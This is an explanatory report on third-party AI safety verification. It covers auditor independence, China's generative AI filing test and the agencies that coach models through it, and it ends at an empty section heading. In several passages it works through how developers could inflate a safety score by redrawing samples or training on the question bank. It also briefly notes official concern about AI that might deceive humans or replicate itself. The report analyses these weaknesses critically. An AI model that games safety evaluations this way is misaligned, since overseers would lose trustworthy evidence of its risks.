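# Third-party AI safety verification as a service: private firms, state-affiliated think tanks and universities

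## What third-party verification is and how its independence can fail

In third-party AI safety verification, a body that is neither an AI developer nor its customer checks the developer's safety claims. That body may be a firm, a charity, a university laboratory or a state institute, and its work may range from a few hundred test questions to a long examination of the developer's records. Accountants and product-testing laboratories do comparable work in other industries, but the practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems still face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

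Third-party verification is meant to address a conflict of interest. A developer that wants to release a model on time also decides whether the model is safe enough to release, which puts pressure on its safety staff. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would only partly help, because much of the relevant detail is confidential for good reason and takes an expert to interpret, so someone trustworthy has to examine it on everyone else's behalf.

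Suppose a fictional company, Orrin, builds Tansy, a chatbot that answers pharmacy customers' questions about medicines. When Orrin's own engineers test Tansy, the check is first-party. When a pharmacy chain tests Tansy before buying it, the check is second-party, because the chain has a user's interest in the product. A check by a laboratory that is independent of Orrin and has no user's interest in Tansy is third-party. These definitions come from ISO/IEC (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies share for all kinds of testing and certification. Under these definitions, if Orrin hires an outside consultant but controls the work, the check is still first-party.

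Sources disagree about who counts as a third party. ISO/IEC count a consumer-protection regulator as a second party because it represents users, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat government AI institutes as third-party evaluators. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on 15 interviews with people who work in or around AI assurance, counts a tester as a third party only if it has no contract with the audited company, and otherwise as a second party. A laboratory hired by Orrin for one project would therefore be third-party to ISO/IEC, provided Orrin does not control it, but second-party to Groves and colleagues, who concede that the distinction blurs in practice. The AI industry mostly follows the looser usage, so readers can infer very little about a tester's independence from the words "third-party" on a test report.

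### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

An evaluation is a test of what a model does or can do. Suppose a laboratory asks Tansy 300 questions about dangerous drug combinations and finds no bad answers. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 1%. If customers ask Tansy 100,000 such questions a month, up to about 1,000 of the answers could be bad despite the perfect score. Even that bound holds only for questions like the ones in the sample.

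The sample also has to be the right one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside testers official guidance on this. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to decide in advance what they mean to measure and then check whether the test measures it, a property known as construct validity. A multiple-choice pharmacology exam would measure Tansy's knowledge of pharmacology but would be weak evidence of what Tansy tells a frightened parent who misspells the name of the drug. The guidance also warns about contamination, in which a model trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones.

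An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. Suppose Orrin claims that a pharmacist reviews every conversation about an overdose within the hour. An auditor would check this claim against the logs, the staff rota and interviews with the pharmacists, because no number of test questions could settle it. The finding covers only the claims within the audit's scope. If Orrin has kept its handling of customers' data out of scope, a clean finding is no evidence that it handles the data well. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let a company honour its commitments in form while the serious risks go unexamined. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor took on trust. They also point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

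Certification is a written attestation that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. In AI, the standard companies advertise most often is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation handles AI. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from AIQI, an international consortium on AI quality, contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual AI systems. Orrin could therefore hold a valid certificate while Tansy gave bad advice. The certificate would show that Orrin had procedures for finding and handling bad advice, which has some value, but a pharmacy customer who saw the logo on the website would likely think it meant more than that.

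Accreditation is the check on the checker. Here the object is no longer Tansy or Orrin but the body that certified Orrin, and an accreditor formally recognises that this body is competent, impartial and consistent. A standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what ISO (2025) expects of bodies that certify against 42001. The chain exists in practice as well: BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page carries the British certifier's claim to be the first body that UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, accredited to certify organisations to that standard. Elsewhere the chain has missing links. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), ministers note that certificates of competence in AI assurance already exist, that their quality is hard to judge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. (Those certificates are for people,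 not companies. Groves and colleagues reserve the word "certification" for people altogether, which is one more reason to ask what exactly a certificate certifies.)

### Why developers buy it

China requires public generative AI services to pass a safety assessment as part of their filing with the regulator. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their models, at least where they can find qualified ones. Companies that sign and comply are presumed to conform to the EU AI Act. A hospital or ministry that cannot test a model itself may also ask for a third party's report before signing a contract, and insurers may ask for one before writing a policy.

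The remaining motive is credibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, says its members seek outside assessment for confidence in safety claims, methodological independence and extra expertise. The buyers are describing their own motives, so some scepticism is in order, but the reasons are plausible, and Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which American and British government testers found problems before release and the developers then fixed them.

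These motives lead developers to want different kinds of verification. A developer that must pass a test by law will reasonably look for the cheapest and most predictable way to pass. A developer selling to hospitals wants a certificate that procurement officers recognise. Only a developer seeking credibility has much reason to want a tester that might fail it, and even that developer would prefer that the tester not publish the failure.

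### Five ways independence fails

ISO/IEC distinguish independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which includes freedom from conflicts of interest. Orrin may have no authority over its auditor, but the auditor may still badly want Orrin to pass. Below, "independence" has its broader, everyday sense, which covers both.

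The best-known conflict is that the **auditee pays**. Orrin picks its auditor from several that compete for the work, and it will pick again next year. An auditor known for severity loses bids to one known for being reasonable, so competition favours leniency even without bribes, and auditors' judgement drifts towards the client who pays them. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result is necessary but insufficient, since the auditor can still see that the next contract might. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, a limit that would be hard to keep in a field with so few frontier developers (those whose general-purpose models are at or near the most capable of their time).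 Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund into which the frontier companies pool their money. Brundage and colleagues decline to choose among the alternatives because the evidence is thin, although experiments on auditor pay in other industries bear on the choice.

Under **access dependence**, a tester relies on the developer's goodwill for the models and information it needs. A charity might take no money from Orrin but test each new version of Tansy a week before release. Orrin has no duty to let it in. If the charity publishes a harsh report, Orrin may not invite it back, which would make it hard for the charity to do the testing it exists to do. It may therefore soften a sentence or leave a finding for a later paper. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure on today's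 evaluators of frontier models, whose work is voluntary for the developer and governed by private contracts that the developer has the leverage to shape. Limited access also restricts what a tester can find. Most evaluators work through the same interface as ordinary users, and the UK government reports that firms under audit may withhold information for confidentiality or because they fear for their systems' security.

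A **dual role** arises when one body helps to write the rules, or to prepare the client, and then judges the result. If Orrin pays a consultancy to design its safety procedures and later pays it to audit them, every fault the auditors find is a fault in their colleagues' work. The conflict is subtler when a laboratory drafts a test standard and sells tests against it. The laboratory gains when the standard suits its own tools, and it faces an awkward choice about whether to say so when the standard turns out to miss something. ISO/IEC note in their vocabulary that the owner of a certification scheme can itself be a body that tests or certifies. The arrangement has some merit, since the people who know how to test are often the only people who know how to write the test. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting, and cite American audit rules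 and European aviation certification as examples.

**Ownership or state control** is the conflict that the ISO/IEC definition of independence fits best. A ministry's laboratory may be fully independent of Orrin but still controlled by the ministry. If the ministry is also responsible for the success of the national AI industry, a failing grade for a leading company is bad news for the laboratory's superiors. If the ministry cares mostly about one kind of risk, the laboratory will mostly test for that one. Budgets and appointments can have these effects without anyone ordering a particular result. A private owner can influence a tester in the same way, as when a testing firm belongs to a group that has invested in the developer. One advantage of state control is that a public budget can free the tester from relying on its clients' money. Brundage and colleagues see a real role for public testers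 but prefer a mostly private system under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire the necessary experts and partly to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution.

Finally, the tester may have **financial or staff ties** to the developer. An auditor who owns Orrin shares loses money by failing Tansy. One who worked at Orrin until last year may be judging a system that friends built, and one who hopes to work there next year has a reason to please the company. The standard remedies are disclosure, a ban on shareholdings and a cooling-off period between jobs. These are harder to apply in AI because many of the people able to examine a frontier model learned how at a frontier company and were paid partly in its shares. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the audited company but let recent employees do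 narrow technical work under someone else's lead. Their paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations whose work already includes testing AI or other products.

The argument about these conflicts rests largely on incentives and analogies with accounting. A conflict of interest is a reason to discount a finding, but it does not prove it false.

### Independence is not competence

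A tester can be free of every tie above and still test badly. Suppose a university group with its own money asks Tansy for instructions on making a poison, gets a refusal each time and reports that Tansy cannot help anyone make one. A rival group rewords the request and gets the instructions at once. The first group's report was honest but wrong because the group neglected elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without elicitation, evaluators may significantly misjudge a model's abilities. For dangerous abilities, this error tends to make the model look safer than it is.

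Buyers also can't easily tell good testers from bad ones. The UK government calls the quality of services on its assurance market "currently unclear". Groves and colleagues' interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature in China and everywhere else. Competence without independence is just as common. Orrin's engineers, for example, very likely know Tansy's weaknesses better than any outside tester will. In principle, accreditation covers both competence and independence, which is the best argument for it.

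### What "safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and context does not always show which is meant. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that in AI discussions it can refer to extreme risks from powerful systems, a model's cybersecurity or the control of politically sensitive content, so some translators write "safety/security". When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, began requiring "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms in its early AI rules, it aimed to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A Chinese Tansy could pass such an evaluation by avoiding forbidden political content, and a foreign reader who saw "passed safety evaluation" might assume that someone had checked its drug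 advice.

*Anquan* covers more than censorship. Sheehan shows that when the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety oversight system in July 2024, it placed the call among threats such as natural disasters and unsafe food and drugs, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the Party's political goals remain central and that parts of the official idea of safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Both can be right about different documents, so it is best to check which risks a test covers before choosing an English term for its result.

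### Six questions

Who pays the tester and who chooses it are separate questions. Orrin could pay a fee into a public pool and have a regulator assign the laboratory, which would remove most of the damage done by the auditee's money. But if Orrin chooses the laboratory, it can shop around for a lenient one even when somebody else pays.

Who writes the test matters because of the dual role, and because a developer that picks the questions can leave out those Tansy fails. The tester's access limits what it can find. With only the public chatbot, a laboratory can sample answers but cannot check the claim about the pharmacists. Outsiders have to judge the work from what the tester publishes, and a one-line pass is nearly useless for that. A report that gives the scope, method and failures lets a second laboratory repeat the test, though some material, such as live test questions or biological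 detail, has to stay private.

If Tansy, with its perfect score and its maker's certificate, wrongly informs a customer that two drugs are safe together, the customer is the first to suffer. ISO/IEC state that an attestation does not in itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, so whether Orrin, the laboratory or the certifier faces any consequences depends on their contracts, liability law and whether an accreditor is willing to withdraw its recognition. If none of these has any force, a laboratory loses nothing by wrongly passing Tansy but may lose Orrin's business by rightly failing it.

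## China's filing test for public AI services

Most of the demand for AI safety testing in China comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The article applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as translated by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In practice, this covers all the usual chatbots and image generators open to the public. Their providers must carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Measures on 10 July 2023, with effect from 15 August, according to 解 and 赵's note for the law firm Han Kun, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The two lawyers add that on 31 July a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling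 developers that they lacked the licences to operate in China.

Article 17 doesn't specify which assessment it means, referring only to "relevant state provisions". *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by another law firm, Zhong Lun, traces the confusion. Chinese regulators had required safety assessments of online news services since 2017, and of any internet service that might sway public opinion since 2018. A draft of the Measures cited the 2018 rules and named the CAC as the recipient of the report, but the final text dropped both details. Developers of large models still submitted reports of more than a hundred pages to the CAC, and the firm's lawyers could not determine the legal basis for this.

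### Two filings and a lighter registration

The older procedure, the algorithm filing, has applied since March 2022 to recommendation algorithms, such as those that order a news feed, and since January 2023 to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, sound or images. The 2022 rules give a provider ten working days after launch to submit its details and a self-assessment report. Bit Wise, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, concluded that this filing is relatively easy and largely a formality.

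Article 17 mentions only the older algorithm filing, but the CAC has built a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI, in which officials test the model before launch. In this report, "filing" alone means this second procedure. A company typically completes the algorithm filing first, and if its product faces the public, the authorities then ask for the generative AI filing as well. The line between public and business products is vague, so some products meant only for businesses may also need the generative AI filing.

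A provider whose app directly calls a model filed by someone else, for instance through a programming interface (API), must register with the local CAC office but does not have to submit a safety assessment report. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it relies on the filed model's results carrying over to the new product. If a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot by adding its own instructions and drug database to a filed model, the chatbot may give answers that nobody examined when the developer filed the model.

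### One model from self-assessment to listing

Suppose a company in Guangzhou trains its own model and builds a Chinese Tansy on it. An undated guide on the city government's website, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the process. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form. It then assesses its own service and assembles a package that includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

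The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its added content filters and one without. This gives examiners better access than ordinary users have, because they can see whether Tansy itself avoids a forbidden answer or produces one that a filter then blocks.

The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If Tansy doesn't meet the requirements, the company revises the paperwork or adjusts the model and submits again. Once the office is satisfied, it sends the file to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and conducts a technical review. If Tansy passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds it to a public list. If it fails at this stage, the company has to start a new filing.

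Practice may differ elsewhere. Some of Bit Wise's sources described provincial offices that tested models themselves, and others described offices that only forwarded documents to Beijing. Like the Guangzhou guide, *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the consultancy Concordia AI, says that both the provincial and central levels must approve.

### The test in the 2025 standard

The company's self-assessment now uses criteria from a national standard, GB/T 45654, published in English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The two agencies issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction expressly links it to filing and registration.

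The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, privacy and reputation. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user, apply to services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

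For the test itself, the provider builds three question banks and draws random samples from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks: 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk, 20 for each of the others | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 graded by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in each check |
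| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks, 20 questions each | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and gender, age and health, 20 questions each | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The last bank prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. Such a chatbot would produce no forbidden content and would get perfect scores on the other two parts. The provider must also have people review at least 4,000 items of its training data, and they must find at least 96% acceptable.

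The standard defines model-generated content as the model's raw output, before any filtering. The public may therefore see far fewer answers with state-forbidden content than the 90% pass mark suggests.

The pass mark is more worrying for the rarer risks because it applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately. Tansy's drug advice falls mainly under two of the 31 risks, endangering health and gross inaccuracy. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on each risk, or 1% of the total, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten on each. Tansy could fail every sampled question on both risks and lose only about two percentage points.

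### Who may carry out the assessment

The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Like the earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), it let providers either assess themselves or commission a third party. A company that assessed itself had to have the report signed by its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the person in charge of the legal side, though one person could sign in two capacities.

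The final standard has no such clause. It mentions third-party evaluation institutions only in its statement of scope, as bodies that may use the text for reference, and omits both the option to commission one and the rule on signatures. It neither requires nor forbids outside help. The agents who prepare filings therefore have a weaker legal basis on paper than they did in 2024, although the filing procedure still requires a report that many companies would struggle to write alone.

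The final standard keeps the 2024 document's bank sizes, minimum samples and pass marks, but merges the separate checks by keyword and by classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) into one technical check. It also moves the list of 31 risks from a normative appendix to one marked "for reference", and the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal thresholds from the main text to a second appendix with the same label. Only the 90% mark remains a requirement in the main text.

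They also dropped a 2024 paragraph on more distant dangers, in which TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Neither text lists these dangers among its 31 risks, so the filing test never measured them, and a frontier developer can pass it without any check on whether its model helps make a pathogen.

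### What a sample of 1,000 can show

Suppose that Tansy would answer 88% of all the questions in a fair bank acceptably, so it should fail. The number of acceptable answers in a random sample of *n* questions has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true rate. With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.88, the mean is 880 and the standard deviation is about 10.3. Tansy needs 900 to pass, which is nearly two standard deviations above the mean and happens about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 92% would fail only about 1% of the time, so the test works reasonably well with one honest sample.

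But the company draws the sample itself. The standard does not limit the number of draws or require the company to report the samples it discards. If the company draws ten fresh samples and submits the best, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.973¹⁰, or about 24%.

The actual rules make this kind of luck harder to exploit, because Tansy must pass both a human check and a software check. With independent samples and accurate grading, a company that kept the best of ten samples for each check would pass both only about 6% of the time. If the bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, each sample covers half of it. If Tansy also always answers a given question the same way, the results vary less between samples, and the chance of passing a given check at least once in ten tries falls to about 4%. A company could avoid this limit by writing new banks.

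Training on the question bank is a much easier way to pass. Suppose Tansy's true rate is only 70%, but its developers have trained it to answer three-quarters of the bank's questions correctly by rote. If it performs at its usual 70% on the rest, its rate on the whole bank is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70, or 92.5%, and it passes a sample of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time. If it has learned the whole bank, it scores 100% on a sample of any size.

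Testing Tansy on more questions from the same bank gives a more precise estimate of its rate on the bank, which is 92.5%, but does not improve the estimate of its rate on the questions customers will ask, which is 70%. Because 92.5% is above the pass mark, a larger sample makes Tansy more likely to pass when it should not.

The standard comes close to recommending this. It suggests that providers build a "safety risk test question bank" during training, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. That bank has a different name from the one in the assessment, but no rule requires providers to keep the two separate or to hold any questions back. The advice is sensible as engineering, since practice on hard questions may well improve Tansy's answers to similar ones, but the resulting score still overstates the improvement. The standard also calls for monthly updates to the bank,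 which would help only if the company tested on the new questions before training on them.

The remedy is for someone else to keep a set of questions that the company never sees. The CAC can do this when it runs its own tests.

### Who tests for the regulator

Little is public about those tests, and no official description exists. Some of the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in the spring of 2024 said that the CAC had outsourced them to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not learn which ones. The lawyers are anonymous, and it is unclear how many of them made the claim or how they knew. Bit Wise also warned that its sources sometimes contradicted each other and that the procedure kept changing. All of the sources expected the tests to centre on content control.

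A later procurement document from Shanghai supports the lawyers' account for at least one city. *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项* requires a contractor to support the Shanghai CAC office until 20 November 2026 by carrying out at least 28 safety assessments of new internet services, supplying tools for testing large models and monitoring generative AI services already online. These assessments cover news services and other applications as well as generative AI, and the document does not show how much weight the results carry in a filing decision. It requires a team of at least ten people besides a project leader but doesn't name the supplier.

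The state pays the contractor, so a contractor that fails a model does not lose the developer as a client. But the same contract requires at least twelve person-months of on-site support, including answering telephone enquiries about generative AI filing and guiding applicants through their paperwork. One supplier therefore coaches applicants and also assesses services like theirs for the regulator. This conflict of interest would be worse if applicants paid for the coaching, and advisers who know the test probably give better advice.

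Local governments also have an interest in getting companies through the filing process. A district office in Shanghai offered up to ¥1.25 million for a supplier to coach local model companies through filing and test their algorithms regularly, as part of a policy to promote the AI industry (上海市徐汇区新型工业化推进办公室, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*, 2025).

### Who wrote the standard

The 2025 standard names 41 drafting organisations. Many of them are developers that must pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. The list also includes RealAI, a private company that sells safety testing, and the security firms Qihoo, Topsec and Sangfor.

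The state bodies include the China Electronics Standardization Institute (listed first), the national certification centre for cybersecurity and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They also include CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which also runs the CAC's website. Eight universities took part, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Zhejiang, as did public laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. CAICT, the ministry think tank that has its own safety benchmark, is not listed.

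The list of names shows that the standard had no author independent of the industry. The companies under test, the firms that might sell them tests and the state bodies that might check the results all helped to write it. One advantage for developers is that they know in advance what the test contains. Developers sit on standards committees in most industries, and they know things about their models that officials do not. The list cannot show who argued for which clause, but the pass marks did not fall between 2024 and 2025, so if the companies pressed for lower ones, they failed.

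### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether the filing test amounts to registration or licensing, and Bit Wise contrasts two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers' observations, writes that many AI firms now only register their safety assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The distinction matters because regulators with licensing power can block a release instead of only recording it, and could one day do so for reasons other than content.

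The wording of the law supports Zhang's view. Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing but does not mention permission, and the 2022 rules it refers to allow companies to file after launch. In practice, though, the process is closer to Sheehan's description. Under the Guangzhou procedure, a company gets its number only after two levels of government have reviewed the model. Bit Wise found that regulators get access before launch and can keep a product offline, and Concordia AI writes that the process "resembles a licensing regime".

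Sheehan's description better fits a company with its own public model. Zhang's fits the older algorithm filing and the lighter registration of apps built on filed models, so the two scholars may partly be describing different procedures.

Unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, a company that files may never receive a formal refusal it can contest. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for a long time. This suits a regulator that wants flexibility.

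### What the counts count

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filed services went through the full procedure, while registered ones directly call a model that the same company or someone else has already filed. Adding the two figures would therefore mix services whose providers submitted a safety assessment with services whose providers did not have to.

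Filings and registrations have both grown quickly. Concordia AI counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. A year later there were 748, along with 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, registrations rose by 520 and filings by 497. In September and October alone, registrations rose by 224 and filings by 133. A growing share of new products on the Chinese market therefore reaches the public through registration, which doesn't require a product to have its own assessment report.

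The totals are cumulative, so they do not show how many services are still running. They also cannot be used to calculate a pass rate, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but Bit Wise notes that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to launch them.

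## Private firms in China: filing agents and safety testers

A company that must write a safety report of a hundred pages or more, build three question banks and satisfy two levels of government will often want to pay for experienced help. In China it can hire a small agent to prepare the paperwork, a specialist firm to test the model, or a large technology company that has added AI testing to its security products. These sellers disclose little about their customers or results. Much of what is known about them comes from ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, whose author inquired about buying agents' services in 2026.

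### Buying a filing on Taobao

The author searched Taobao, China's largest e-commerce site, for "AI evaluation testing" and found many sellers whose services matched the CAC's requirements, although they rarely mentioned the CAC. The author then posed as a student start-up from Peking University that had fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen, Alibaba's freely available model. The first sellers asked technical questions about the product, got poor answers and broke off contact. Using a better cover story, invented with help from the chatbot Claude, the author got other sellers to talk on the messaging app WeChat.

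Their quotes for a generative AI filing ran from ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about US$2,000 to $11,000) and seemed negotiable. Help with the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, was notably cheaper. One seller said that it writes the filing documents in 15 working days, the client optimises the model, and the CAC then takes about four months to review the application. That seller offers a full refund if the CAC rejects the materials. Some others offer to keep revising the documents until the CAC accepts them.

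These quotes are offers to an imaginary customer. ChinaTalk bought nothing and does not say how many sellers replied, so the quotes show roughly what a small company would have to pay, but not how many companies pay it or how many of those pass.

What clients get for their money is also unclear. The sellers told ChinaTalk that a company could file by itself, but that in some industries the documents run to more than 500 pages, and they hinted at special knowledge of how the review works. Some of this is sales talk, since Guangzhou publishes an official guide to the steps and materials. But a company can't learn from a general guide why its own model failed. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 in which an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a CAC team audited the firm in its conference room. The company failed the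 first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear". It asked its peers, guessed at the problem, adjusted the model and passed some months later.

An agent with thirty clients would see thirty sets of objections, and companies would have reason to pay for that experience even if the agent had never met an official. The Financial Times also cited staff at groups that help companies through the filing process, so the trade existed by the summer of 2024.

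Potential customers include companies with no background in AI. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), 163 generative models in Beijing had passed the national filing by 11 November 2025, including a virtual assistant from Mercedes-Benz's car sales company in China. Mercedes-Benz can afford good lawyers, but a five-person start-up faces the same requirements, as ChinaTalk points out, and would find even ¥15,000 and a few months of waiting a burden.

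### What a refund rewards

Suppose an agent charges a fee *F*, refunds it if the application is rejected, and expects approval with probability *p*. The agent's expected income is *pF*. Extra work on the application raises that expected income by *F* times the increase in *p*, so the agent can expect to earn nothing more from work that doesn't change the chance of approval.

Suppose an agent charges ¥50,000 to file the Chinese Tansy and has a week to spare, which would cost ¥3,000 in wages. If spending that week on Tansy's answers to political questions would raise the chance of approval from 70% to 90%, the work is worth 0.20 × ¥50,000, or ¥10,000, and the agent does it. Spending the week checking whether Tansy confuses two drugs with similar names might raise the chance by only half a percentage point, because so few of the sampled questions concern the relevant risks. That is worth ¥250,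 less than the wages, so the agent doesn't do it. If the agent happens to find the drug problem anyway, reporting it could delay both the filing and the fee.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is close to a minimum requirement for auditors. Filing agents openly charge such fees, but most of them don't claim to be auditors. They are closer to tax preparers, whose clients pay to have a return accepted. For a start-up that cannot judge the quality of the work in advance, a refund if the filing is rejected is sensible protection. But the agent's paperwork includes a safety assessment. Under a refund contract, the agent who writes the assessment earns nothing if the filing is rejected, and the developer who submits it wants to launch. The official who tests the model may be the first person in the process with no financial stake in approval.

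The refund may also cost the sellers less than it seems. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said companies can usually adjust the model and try again. If so, outright rejections are rare, and so are refunds. The offer ChinaTalk quotes leaves it unclear who bears the loss if the documents are fine but the model, which is the client's responsibility, is the problem. For the client, delay is probably the bigger risk. ChinaTalk puts the usual review at two to five months and warns that a failed application could make the whole process take a year.

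### Subsidies for a filed model

Local governments sometimes pay companies for having a filed model. According to ChinaTalk, cities and districts across China link filing status to one-off rewards, research reimbursements, computing subsidies and vouchers for using models. The headline sums can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of yuan. A ¥500,000 reward would be at least six times the most expensive quote on Taobao.

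Few applicants can count on that much. ChinaTalk found that filing is usually necessary for support but not sufficient. Many schemes seem to accept only first-time filers, require a model of a certain size or a locally incorporated company, cap the annual payout, or make applicants compete. A start-up with a one-in-ten chance of the ¥500,000 reward can expect ¥50,000 on average, enough for a mid-range agent but not the most expensive one.

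Where a subsidy does depend on filing, it makes approval more valuable to the developer and leaves the value of finding a fault where it was. Little of the money need reach a tester, either. The 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for subsidy applications from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, offers vouchers for renting computing power, calling other companies' models and buying training data. The computing voucher expressly excludes storage, network and security services. (The Shanghai district that hired a supplier to coach local companies through filing was paying for help more directly.)

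### Coaching a model for the test

Some agencies work on the model as well as the documents. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a "cottage industry" of these agencies. They operate like test-preparation schools, helping companies train their chatbots to meet the censorship requirements, including the 95% refusal rule. ChinaTalk, citing the same newspaper, describes databases of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, ten to thirty-five times the minimum size of the standard's main question bank.

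Drilling on that scale is not necessarily cheating. A model trained on 50,000 varied questions about Party history will probably answer new ones as the CAC wishes, so for political content, preparing for the test may produce much the same behaviour the regulator wants. Test preparation is less likely to make a model safe in other areas. China Media Project contrasts the standard's question bank with the usual risk tests on matters such as suicide and radicalisation, and a firm that prepares models according to the test's weighting has little reason to spend time on those matters.

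Filing agents that serve many developers could also weaken the best protection against rote learning, a set of questions that the developer never sees. Under the Guangzhou procedure, the developer gives officials accounts on its own service, so its servers presumably receive every question the officials type. If the CAC kept 5,000 secret questions and picked 500 at random for each model, an agent that collected the logs of ten clients would have seen about 65% of the questions (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and after twenty clients about 88%. ChinaTalk does not report any agent doing this, and the CAC could counter it by writing new questions often.

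### RealAI and BotSmart

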